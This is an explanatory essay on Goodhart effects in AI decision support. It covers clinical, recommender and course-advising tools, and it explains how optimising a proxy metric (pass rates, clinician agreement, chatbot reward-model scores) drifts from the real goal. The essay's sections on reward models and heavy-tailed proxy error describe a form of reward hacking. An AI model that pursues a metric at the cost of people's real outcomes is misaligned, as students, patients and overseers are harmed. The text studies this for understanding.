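# Goodhart effects in AI decision support: how systems that pursue a metric change recommendations and outcomes over time

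## Decision support, metrics and the feedback loop between them

A decision support system is software that predicts outcomes or recommends actions to a person or organisation, who then makes the decision. The people who run such a system usually judge whether it works by a number, such as the share of alerts that doctors accept, the minutes that viewers watch, or the number of students who pass. A Goodhart effect occurs when selecting for that number moves the recommendations away from the purpose it was chosen to represent. The name comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who saw something similar happen to monetary targets in the 1970s. In a system that learns, the effect can build up over time, because recommendations influence what people do, and developers fit the next version to records of that behaviour.

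One form of decision support is a clinical risk score, which uses a hospital patient's age, vital signs and test results to estimate the chance that the patient will soon deteriorate. Another is a content recommender, which picks and orders the posts or videos a user sees. A third is a chatbot built on a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text), which users can ask for advice about, for example, a job offer or a rash.

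A prediction estimates what will happen, a recommendation proposes what to do, and a decision is made by whoever has the power to act. The three are easy to tell apart in a hospital, where a patient's risk score is the prediction, a rule such as "call the emergency team above this threshold" turns it into a recommendation, and a nurse decides whether to call. They are harder to separate in a video feed, where the software estimates which video the user will watch longest and puts it first, and the user's decision may be just to let it play. A chatbot usually gives its user advice without showing a prediction.

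A good prediction can support a bad recommendation. Suppose a hospital's records show that patients who received a certain drug died more often than others. Receiving the drug may then predict death quite well. But if doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients, severity of illness explains both the treatment and the deaths, and withholding the drug would save nobody. Statisticians call this confounding, where a common cause of the action and the outcome makes the action look more or less effective than it is. A system that favours whatever has accompanied good outcomes in the past carries the confounding in its records into its recommendations.

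### Goals, metrics and three versions of one idea

The goal (G) is what the people responsible want to achieve, such as patients who recover or users who think their time was well spent. Goals tend to be hard to measure or slow to appear. The metric (M) is the number developers use to score or train the system. It is a proxy when it stands in for the goal because the two have been correlated in the past. Using a proxy is reasonable, since a hospital that waited ten years for survival data before changing anything would learn very slowly.

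How far a proxy can mislead depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects actions that score well on the metric. Choosing the better-scoring of two treatments applies little pressure, while searching thousands of options every week and keeping the top scorer applies a lot and can lead to actions that past records barely cover.

Goodhart's case came from central banking. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog without its original source, explains that central banks wanted to control inflation but needed a more immediate target, so each chose the measure of the money supply that had tracked national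 income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

That pattern prompted Goodhart to remark at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". According to the same account, he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, with no deeper theory.

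The best-known wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile formulated his own law while working on the evaluation of social programmes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social processes it should monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors who were paid for raising pupils' test scores taught the answers to items on the final test.

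These three claims differ. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, which can fail without anyone cheating. Strathern's is about the measure itself and is absolute, in that any measure that becomes a target stops being a good one. Campbell's is a matter of degree and adds a second harm, since in Texarkana the score lost its meaning and the teaching also suffered. Popular use has loosened the idea further. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, defines it as the observation that measuring something changes people's behaviour, which would make it apply even to a number that nobody acts on.

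For decision support, Goodhart's own version of the law is the most useful, because it leaves open how the relationship fails and how badly. Strathern's is too strong as a general rule. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi point out in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that researchers have built formal models to separate cases where optimising a proxy serves the goal from cases where it does harm. Theorists commonly sort the mechanisms of failure into four kinds.

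Goodhart himself helped model how people manipulate the data behind software predictions. In *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), a statistician fits a linear model to honest records and then publishes it. The people it is applied to can then alter their own data, at a cost, to get a higher predicted outcome. Suppose that moving a variable by an amount *a* costs *ca*²/2, where *c* sets how expensive the change is, and that the variable has weight *β* in the model. The best choice is to move it by *β*/*c*, which raises the prediction by *β*²/*c*, and these errors add up across variables. People therefore gain more from manipulating the variables the model relies on most heavily. A statistician who foresees this can subtract the expected inflation from every prediction, but people still manipulate their data because anyone who stopped would receive a prediction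 that was too low.

Unlike the Texarkana contractors and the people in this model, patients and students who ask for advice often have no reason to game the metric. The metric can still stop tracking the goal during normal operation if the system learns from its own use.

### The feedback loop

The cycle begins when the system uses the information on file about a case to recommend an action or rank several. A person then accepts, changes or ignores the recommendation. Software records the case, the recommendation, the action taken and, some time later, an outcome. The record shows only the outcome of the action the person took. Developers then score the system by computing the metric from these records. The score leaves out outcomes that appear after the scoring period or happen to people who have moved away. Finally, developers retrain the system on data gathered while an earlier version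 was in use, and the new version starts making recommendations.

On the first pass through this loop, the system learns from data produced under the baseline policy, meaning the decisions people made before the system was introduced. On the second, some of the data come from people who followed its advice. Unless somebody kept a comparison group, it may be impossible to tell from the records what would have happened without the system. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performativity.

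A system can come to favour an action in three ways. Developers can train it on the metric, adjusting the software until its choices score well on past records. They can also leave the metric out of training but repeatedly test several versions on different groups of users and keep whichever raises it. After enough rounds, the surviving design favours actions that raise the metric. Users can also influence the system by repeatedly accepting one kind of advice and ignoring another, if developers count acceptance as success or feed it back as training data. Someone who inspected only the training code would find the first of these influences but could miss the other two.

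A system's recommendations can drift even if the system has no intentions. A risk score, for example, can be a weighted sum of laboratory values, and its recommendations can still drift if people keep using the wrong metric to choose the weights.

### A loop built on clinicians' overrides

In April 2026, a group at the health company Altitude published an unusually explicit design for such a loop in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians ignore much of the advice that software gives them. In a review the group cites, override rates for medication alerts ranged from 46% to 96% across studies. Hospitals tend to treat an override as a failure, but Singh and colleagues propose using it as training data, because a clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has shown which action they think is better for that patient.

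Their main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, which guidelines support, but the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The software logs the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action taken, the clinician's identity and the clinic's payment arrangement. It adds the patient's outcome once it is known, such as whether the patient was hospitalized within 90 days.

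From these records developers train a reward model, which assigns a value *R* to each action for a given patient and setting. The model treats the chance that a clinician prefers an alternative *a′* to the recommendation *r* as

P(*a′* preferred to *r*) = σ( *β*(*κ*) × [*R*(*a′*) − *R*(*r*)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The term *κ* is an estimate between 0 and 1 of the clinician's skill in the relevant field, and *β* grows with it, so the choices of skilled clinicians count for more. The actions with the highest *R* become the next recommendations. Singh and colleagues suggest updating the skill estimates weekly and the reward model monthly, with a joint re-estimation every quarter.

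The weighting is meant to prevent "suppression bias". For example, 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians might override the heart-failure recommendation because they have never started the drug themselves and do not trust their skill. A model that counted every override equally would rate referral as the better action and stop recommending the drug. Acceptance rates would rise as the advice moved towards what clinicians find comfortable.

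Developers train the reward model on clinicians' choices, then test it against patients' outcomes in held-out records. If the actions it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes, they reject it and start again. Neither model's training objective includes outcomes. Here, the goal is better health over time, the metric is agreement with skilled clinicians, and outcomes serve as an outside check.

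The design depends heavily on that check because its estimate of skill is circular. It rates a clinician as skilled when the reward model predicts that clinician's choices well, so a doctor who is right where the model is wrong will look less skilled and lose influence over the next version. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that without outcomes the process could settle on the clinicians' shared bias. But using outcomes reintroduces confounding, because a patient who is hospitalized after a referral might have been hospitalized anyway. Outcome records are also incomplete because patients change insurers or receive care elsewhere, and they capture slow decline, which the design should help prevent, much less well than deaths and hospital stays.

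Singh and colleagues also describe a failure that their weighting does not fix. Once the system stops showing a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so no new data arrive to correct the mistake. Override rates stay low and the models look stable while a group of patients goes without a referral it needs. A falling override rate among skilled clinicians, one of the design's own measures of progress, can therefore be misleading. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally reintroducing disfavoured recommendations on test cases, comparing the output with guidelines, and keeping a list of what the system no longer recommends. The whole approach is a proposal that grew out of work on a single platform, and they say they will report tests of its predictions separately.

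### An invented example: the college advising tool

Suppose a college gives its students a tool that recommends courses before each term. Each student decides which ones to take, perhaps after talking to a human adviser. The college wants its students to complete their degrees, but that takes years, so it scores the tool on the term's pass rate, which is available within weeks of the exams. The pass rate is a reasonable proxy because students who keep failing courses seldom graduate.

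At the end of each term the registrar's office records which courses each student took and who passed, and the developers retrain the tool on the enlarged file. The tool may come to favour certain courses because they have been associated with passing in that file, because the college tried two versions of the tool and kept the one with the higher pass rate, or because students readily accept suggestions that look manageable. If well-prepared students have always chosen a particular course, the data are confounded from the start, because the course's high pass rate reflects the students at least as much as the course. Nobody in this college cheats, and the teachers grade as they did before, but it is unclear whether the courses that raise the pass rate also bring students nearer to a degree.

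### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical work can prove that, under stated assumptions, a metric and a goal must diverge or cannot diverge, but it cannot establish whether a real college meets those assumptions. In simulations, researchers can run the loop for many rounds and observe the goal throughout, although the simulated people respond only as they were programmed to. Randomised experiments provide the best evidence that a system changed what real people did, but most end long before the system has been retrained several times. Auditors can measure how far a metric has diverged from a goal in a system already in use, and for whom. They often cannot tell whether the loop caused the gap or the first version already had it. A case report shows that something happened at least once, sometimes with valuable detail about who decided what, but not how often it happens elsewhere.

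## Theory: why the best-scoring action may not serve the goal

A recommendation can fail to serve the goal even before any feedback from earlier recommendations reaches the system. Suppose a decision support system recommends whichever action scores highest based on a fixed set of past records, and nobody retrains it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four effects that can make the metric diverge from the goal here. In the basic version of its model, a decision-maker who cannot observe the goal sets a threshold and allows only the options whose metric reaches it. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure.

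### Regressional effects and the optimiser's curse

A regressional effect occurs because selecting for a noisy metric also selects for the noise. If a college ranks its courses by last year's pass rate, the course at the top is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky year.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of the goal, and let G and ξ both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose an option scores M = 3. G and ξ have the same distribution and must add up to 3, so by symmetry each has an expected value of 1.5. The option is better than average, but only half as good as it looks. More generally, the goal's expected share of the score equals its share of the variance:

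E[G | M = *m*] = *m* × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(ξ)]

If the error had a variance of 3, a score of 3 would imply an expected G of only 0.75.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of their effects, since every inexact metric produces it. Under these assumptions it is also fairly harmless, because G keeps improving as the number of options grows, even though the gap between M and G widens. Picking the better-scoring of two options gives an average M of 0.80 and an average G of 0.40, while picking the best of a thousand gives 4.58 and 2.29. Selecting on G directly would give an average G of 0.56 with two options and 3.24 with a thousand. Selecting on M therefore achieves about 71% of the possible improvement in both cases, which equals the correlation between M and G.

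Decision analysts call a closely related effect the optimiser's curse (Smith and Winkler, 2006). An analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, the estimate for the chosen alternative is too high on average, because an alternative is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

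The disappointment gets smaller as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulated figures after finding an error in the simulation, but the pattern remained.

Their remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with what the analyst expected beforehand. When every estimate is equally noisy and the analyst expects the same of every option, the adjustment lowers the winner's estimate without changing which option wins. When some estimates are noisier than others, it can change the winner. Suppose true pass rates across a college's courses average 80%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. In one course all 10 students passed, and in another 92% of 400 students did. Ten students give a noisy estimate, so the first course's adjusted rate drops to about 86%, while the second's drops only to about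 91%. A tool that ranked courses by their raw pass rates would recommend the first course, even though the second probably has the higher true rate.

### Extremal, causal and adversarial effects

An extremal effect occurs when optimizing a metric leads to an action outside the range where people have observed the metric and goal together. Suppose doctors have prescribed between 5 and 20 milligrams of a drug, and within that range blood pressure fell in almost a straight line as the dose rose. A dosing tool that extends the line may recommend 80 milligrams, where the benefit has levelled off and the side effects are serious. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the line was an approximation. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which a different process takes over at the extreme. For example, someone who watches an hour of video a night may be interested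 in it, but someone who watches six hours may be unable to sleep. Collecting more records of the usual kind reduces regressional error but does little to prevent extremal effects, since those records contain hardly any 80-milligram doses or six-hour nights.

In a causal Goodhart effect, acting on the world changes the relationship that made the metric informative. Infection causes fever, so temperature is a reasonable guide to whether a patient is recovering. If a hospital scores a tool's treatment advice on temperature, the tool may come to recommend drugs that lower fever without treating the infection, and temperature then carries much less information about recovery. A similar failure can occur when someone acts on a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which makes scores on two tests less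 closely correlated. They add that the pupils need not be worse off.

Some causal effects can occur without a misunderstanding. A planner may use a good model of wind speed to decide where to put windmills, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind.

Adversarial effects involve other people with their own goals. The best-known example is the cobra effect, named after a probably apocryphal story in which colonial officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes. In decision support, a course provider whose income depends on a tool's recommendations might make its exams easier. This resembles the model in which people alter their own data to get a better prediction, except that the provider changes the thing being measured.

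Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler version in which nobody offers the other party an incentive. For example, a publisher who knows that the tool tends to select courses with high pass rates might place its textbook in leniently graded courses, whether or not they are good. This may gain the publisher nothing across the whole catalogue, but lenient courses are overrepresented among those the tool selects, and therefore so is the textbook.

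### Confounding: the tutoring figures

The invented college from the previous section shows how a tool can go wrong with no adversary and very little noise. Suppose 1,000 students took a course. Half arrived well prepared and half were struggling, and the struggling students were much more likely to get a tutor.

| Students | With a tutor | Pass rate | Without a tutor | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
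| 500 strong | 50 | 95% | 450 | 90% |
| 500 struggling | 400 | 65% | 100 | 50% |
| All 1,000 | 450 | 68% | 550 | 83% |

If tutoring causes the difference within each row, it raises a strong student's chance of passing by 5 percentage points and a struggling student's by 15. But in the bottom row, which combines the two groups, tutoring appears to lower the pass rate by 15 points, because most tutored students were struggling and most untutored students were strong. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

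A tool that follows the correlation will advise students against tutoring. About 76% of the students pass now. If they all followed the tool's advice, 70% would pass, and if they all got tutors, 80% would. The tool therefore does badly on its own metric, even before the college retrains it on the results.

This failure comes from treating a comparison between different students as the effect of an action, and it would occur even if the pass rate were a good proxy for a degree. If the registrar's file records students' preparation, the developers can compare equally prepared students and estimate the effect of tutoring correctly. Without that record, adding ten thousand more students would make the estimate more precise but still wrong. An experiment that assigned tutors at random would solve the problem, because preparation would then be about the same in both groups.

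### The surrogate paradox

Some actions raise the metric without serving the goal. Suppose the tool recommends an easy elective in place of a required statistics course. An experiment might confirm that following this advice raises students' pass rate that term, but the students would still need statistics to graduate.

Medicine has a much more serious example. People who survive a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and doctors knew that patients with many of them were more likely to die. Many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the United States in the late 1980s, tested whether such drugs did prevent deaths. Its investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.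 More patients died on the drugs encainide and flecainide than on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial early.

In medical research, a surrogate is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

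The causal effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe explains only part of this. If irregular beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, a drug that suppressed them and did nothing else would not change mortality. For deaths to rise, the drug must also cause harm, for example by provoking a more dangerous rhythm.

The paradox can also arise because effects that are each good on average can combine to cause harm. A different drug might suppress irregular beats in 80 patients for whom they are harmless and increase them in 20 for whom they are deadly. On average, the drug reduces irregular beats and patients with fewer of them live longer, but the drug still causes deaths among the 20.

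Confounding and the surrogate paradox call for different evidence. A randomised experiment that measured pass rates would have exposed the mistake about tutoring. But randomisation would not have exposed the harm from the drugs if the experiment had measured only heartbeats, because the drugs did improve that metric. The investigators had to count deaths to discover the harm.

### When more pressure is useless and when it is harmful

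In the normal example, selecting harder on the metric always improved the goal. Whether this holds elsewhere depends largely on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Values many times larger than usual almost never occur in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution or adults' heights, but they occur occasionally in a heavy-tailed one, such as the number of views per online video.

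When the error is light-tailed, an option usually needs both a high goal value G and a fairly large error ξ to get a very high score, but when the error is heavy-tailed, an enormous ξ is enough on its own. A search through many options will eventually find one with an enormous error, and that option has no particular tendency to be good.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) worked this out for several pairs of distributions, and the error was independent of the goal in all but one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) then dropped the independence assumption. Several of their results concern a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding a value *x* falls only as a power of *x*.

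| Goal | Error | What happens to the goal as pressure rises | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, possibly correlated with the goal but less variable | Keeps rising | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
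| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | Rises, and the metric becomes an excellent guide | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Power law, with the thickest tail where the goal is worst | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

Majka and El-Mhamdi call the first row "benign". As selection tightens, the correlation between metric and goal among the highest scorers shrinks towards zero, so the metric ranks them less and less reliably, but the group as a whole keeps getting better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that this decline is extremely slow when errors are independent and normal. Their approximation implies that a metric with an initial correlation of 0.98 with the goal remains useful until selection is down to about the top five options in a million.

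Selecting only the highest-scoring options can be much riskier when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough lower limit of √(1/ρ² − 1) on the fraction of options selected, where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal over all options. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the best-scoring half. With 0.99 it is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995. Few metrics in health care or education have a correlation close to that.

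But this limit does not always hold. When the goal itself has a heavy tail, some options are good enough to score as high as those with large errors. In one such case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed, the metric became counterproductive only at about the top one in four million, even though the error had a much thicker tail than the goal.

"Harmful" also has a limited meaning when the error is independent of the goal. In the third row of the table, too much pressure loses the gains from moderate pressure, and the result approaches that of choosing at random. The result can be worse than random only if the error depends on the goal, so that the options with the most inflated scores tend to be bad ones. An elective with very lenient grading and little content would be an example.

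Dependence can do damage even when both distributions are normal. If the goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance (a measure of how far they move together) is *c*, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for a high threshold *m* the average goal is approximately

E[G | M > *m*] ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that *a* + *c* is positive. Without that assumption, the sum can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, for example, the average goal falls by a quarter of a point for each point the threshold rises. Knowing that the errors are normal is therefore not enough to predict the benign outcome.

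A developer cannot judge the danger from the thickness of the tail alone, because its effect depends on whether the error is independent of the goal. Under independence, thicker tails are worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors are more likely when the goal is low, and a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster. The average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *m* is the threshold and *b* is here the exponent of the power law, with a larger *b* meaning a thinner tail. Multiplying the threshold by ten cuts the goal a hundredfold when *b* is 3 and a thousandfold when *b* is 4.

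El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a toy content recommender to show how such errors might arise from an ordinary mistake. Their simulated user has a fixed underlying taste, but the user's requests drift towards what the recommender has already shown. The mistake is that the metric underestimates this drift. They drew 100,000 versions of the recommender, which differed in how strongly they reacted to the user's answers, and the correlation between the metric and the true satisfaction score was 0.8. Yet the version with the best metric had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version with the best true score. This shows that choosing the candidate with the best metric can give a very poor result even when the correlation across all candidates is 0.8. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this is not compelling evidence about real recommenders, and the result depends on the numbers they chose.

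### Evidence about the tails of real metrics

A few researchers have tried to find out which kind of tail a real metric has. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results similar to those in the table. If the goal has no upper limit and the error is independent of the goal and sufficiently light-tailed, raising the threshold increases the expected goal without limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal returns to its starting value as the threshold rises.

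They then examined two open-source reward models, which developers use in place of human judgement to score a chatbot's replies during training. The larger model's scores for 16,000 passages written by a chatbot were approximately normally distributed. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random text also looked normal, but it was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random text were. A deliberate search for text with extreme scores produced only small gains.

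This is some evidence that proxies of this kind can withstand a fair amount of optimization pressure, and that heavy-tailed error is not universal. The evidence is indirect, however, because Kwa and colleagues inferred the tail of the error from the tail of the score, and they think the independence assumption is probably false in practice. They also examined only two fairly small models, and they warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

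The extreme cases in these theorems cannot occur for many decision support metrics. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, for example, so its error is also bounded. Watch time and revenue have much more room for outliers. A bounded metric can still mislead badly if the college chooses among hundreds of courses and the most lenient ones are the worst.

### What the metric leaves out

A proxy can fail even without random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a metric that perfectly measures some of the things people care about and ignores the rest. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another. A machine keeps raising its score on a fixed metric that includes only some of the attributes.

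One of their examples is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the metric, because the other two are harder to measure.

An even split gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Maximising the metric raises revenue and engagement quality to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1. If the recommender starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue, the total rises at first, because giving up a little diversity adds a lot of revenue. Later, each gain in revenue is smaller than the loss of diversity it requires, so the total falls.

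Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the metric will be at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which optimising any incomplete metric eventually leads to an arbitrarily bad outcome. The most important is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to do serious damage, and the metric must stay fixed while the machine continues to optimise it.

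A course-advising tool only partly meets these conditions. Students have a limited number of terms, so easy courses displace required ones, and if the tool counted only passes, nothing in its metric would limit how many easy courses it recommended. But degree rules require a minimum level of some of the omitted attributes, and advisers would probably object long before students ran out of terms.

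The same model also supports the everyday use of proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that close to the starting point, any improvement in a suitable metric is a real improvement. The metric must include the attributes for which a given amount of resources produces the most value at that point. The machine must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only when this helps to improve the metric. Without this assumption, no gain is guaranteed, since a machine could destroy any amount of diversity for a trivial increase in revenue. The distance from the starting point over which the result holds depends on the problem, and the theorem gives no general figure for it.

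### Objectives that score only outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) examines how much a developer would have to tell a very capable system about human preferences to make its objective safe. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not how the system brought them about. A tool scored on whether students pass has such an objective, while a tool trained to imitate good advisers does not.

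Marklund and colleagues compare two systems that have no information about what people want. The first also has no information about its environment, like a robot with random settings, which will probably fall over and lie there. The second has perfect information about its environment and pursues an arbitrary objective with great skill. They argue that the first is useless but mostly harmless, while the second could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold chosen between the performance levels of these two systems.

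Their main theorem is that a proxy which keeps a fully informed system above the threshold must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about people's true preferences, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each outcome has an average chance, over possible environments, that such a system could bring it about if it tried, and *p* is the highest of these averages. Because any given outcome may be unattainable, the proxy must in effect identify many acceptable alternatives. *D* increases as the safety threshold moves further above what a system would achieve by skilfully pursuing an arbitrary objective.

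The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, and that the range of attainable results is unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption rules out generalisation. They prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with the same value, but even then the system learns nothing about one group from another. Human preferences have far more structure than that. For example, a student who would hate to fail chemistry would presumably hate to fail biology too.

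The required information is not always prohibitive. Rewards in the model run from −1 to 1. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the comparison value for an arbitrary objective is 0.01, and *p* is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is roughly 0.3 megabytes, much less than developers routinely collect. Marklund and colleagues have much longer and more complicated outcomes in mind, such as everything that happens while a coding system maintains a company's software. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them. Their conclusion therefore requires that acceptable outcomes be extraordinarily rare and that the system can find the exact optimum, and a tool that recommends one of thirty courses meets neither condition.

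They also prove a more encouraging result, Goldilocks' Law, about a system that balances its proxy score against a penalty for departing from a set of uninformed policies, ways of acting chosen without knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some level of pressure make this system do better on average than any uninformed policy. The proof assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes. It also assumes that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, since otherwise choosing between them would gain nothing. The theorem shows that a useful level of pressure exists but gives no method for finding it. Staying close to the baseline policy, a related practical approach, needs testing on real systems.

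Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers of general-purpose AI can neither specify their intentions exactly nor train a system that satisfies the specification exactly. Under strong optimisation, they say, the resulting gap will plausibly mean that improving the metric harms the goal, and nobody can predict when this will begin. They conclude that developers should assume this danger by default and limit how far they optimise such systems.

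The mathematics that Maier and colleagues rely on does not establish their claim about the default. Under the theorems, the outcome can be good or bad, depending on the tails and on how the error relates to the goal, and not knowing which case applies is no evidence for the bad one. Kwa and colleagues' measurements, though limited, suggest the good one. Maier and colleagues' claim that the turning point is hard to locate in advance is better supported, because the turning point depends on the difference between M and G, which a developer who sees only M cannot observe. At the college, the pass rate could keep rising smoothly for several terms after the advice had begun to delay students' degrees.

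## Theory: what happens when recommendations change the data the system learns from

The mistake about tutoring came from a fixed set of records. When the developers retrain the tool on the results of its own advice, the new data can correct the mistake, preserve it, or lead the tool to a worse one.

### Two more rounds of course advice

In round one, about 76% of the college's 1,000 students passed, and confounding made tutoring look harmful. Suppose the tool therefore advises against tutoring, and everyone complies except 100 struggling students who keep their tutors. In round two, 90% of the 500 strong students pass, as do 65% of the 100 tutored students and 50% of the other 400 struggling students. The college's pass rate falls to 71.5%.

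The fall might worry the developers, but they cannot find its cause in the new records, where 65% of students with a tutor passed, compared with 72% of those without one. The gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 7, but tutoring still looks harmful, so the retrained tool keeps advising against it. If nobody recorded how well prepared the students were, the developers might well blame the fall on a weaker intake.

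In round three, the tool starts recommending an easier course, which 85% of struggling students pass. The 400 struggling students without tutors switch to it, and everyone else does the same as before. The pass rate rises to 85.5%, the highest so far.

Suppose that 45% of struggling students who take the ordinary course with a tutor complete their degrees, compared with 40% of those who take it without one and 30% of those who take the easier course.

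| Round | What the 500 struggling students do | Pass rate, all students | Degrees among struggling students |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400 have tutors, 100 do not | 76% | 220 |
| Two | 100 have tutors, 400 do not | 71.5% | 205 |
| Three | 100 have tutors, 400 take the easier course | 85.5% | 165 |

Confounding caused the damage in round two, when both the pass rate and the number of degrees fell. In round three the pass rate rose by 14 points while the number of degrees fell by another 40, because the easier course raises the pass rate without helping students earn degrees. Each new term also adds records of only 100 struggling students with tutors, compared with 400 in round one, so the system is slower to collect the evidence that could show that tutoring works.

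### Stable models and optimal models

The idea that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a newspaper forecasts voter turnout, and actual turnout changes smoothly with the forecast. Turnout cannot fall below a forecast of 0% or exceed a forecast of 100%, so at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must equal the turnout it produces.

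Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, extended this reasoning to models that developers retrain. A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. Using the model produces a distribution of cases and outcomes, *D*(θ), which can differ from one model to another. A loss function scores the model's errors, with lower values for better predictions. Retraining means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the current model produced:

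θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average loss on *D*(θ(current)).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produces leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data its own deployment would produce. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction.

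Their coin can be recast as a college that shows students their predicted chance of passing. Half the students are well prepared, and half are not. If the college showed everyone 50%, then 60% of the prepared students and 40% of the unprepared would pass. A higher prediction encourages students and a lower one discourages them, so that each point above or below 50% moves the real chance by 0.2 points in the same direction. The model predicts 50 + *s* for prepared students and 50 − *s* for the others, and the developers refit *s* every term:

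*s*(next) = 10 + 0.2 × *s*(current).

*s* starts at zero, rises to 10, 12, 12.4 and 12.48, and settles at 12.5. The stable model predicts pass rates of 62.5% and 37.5%, which are exactly the shares of students who pass.

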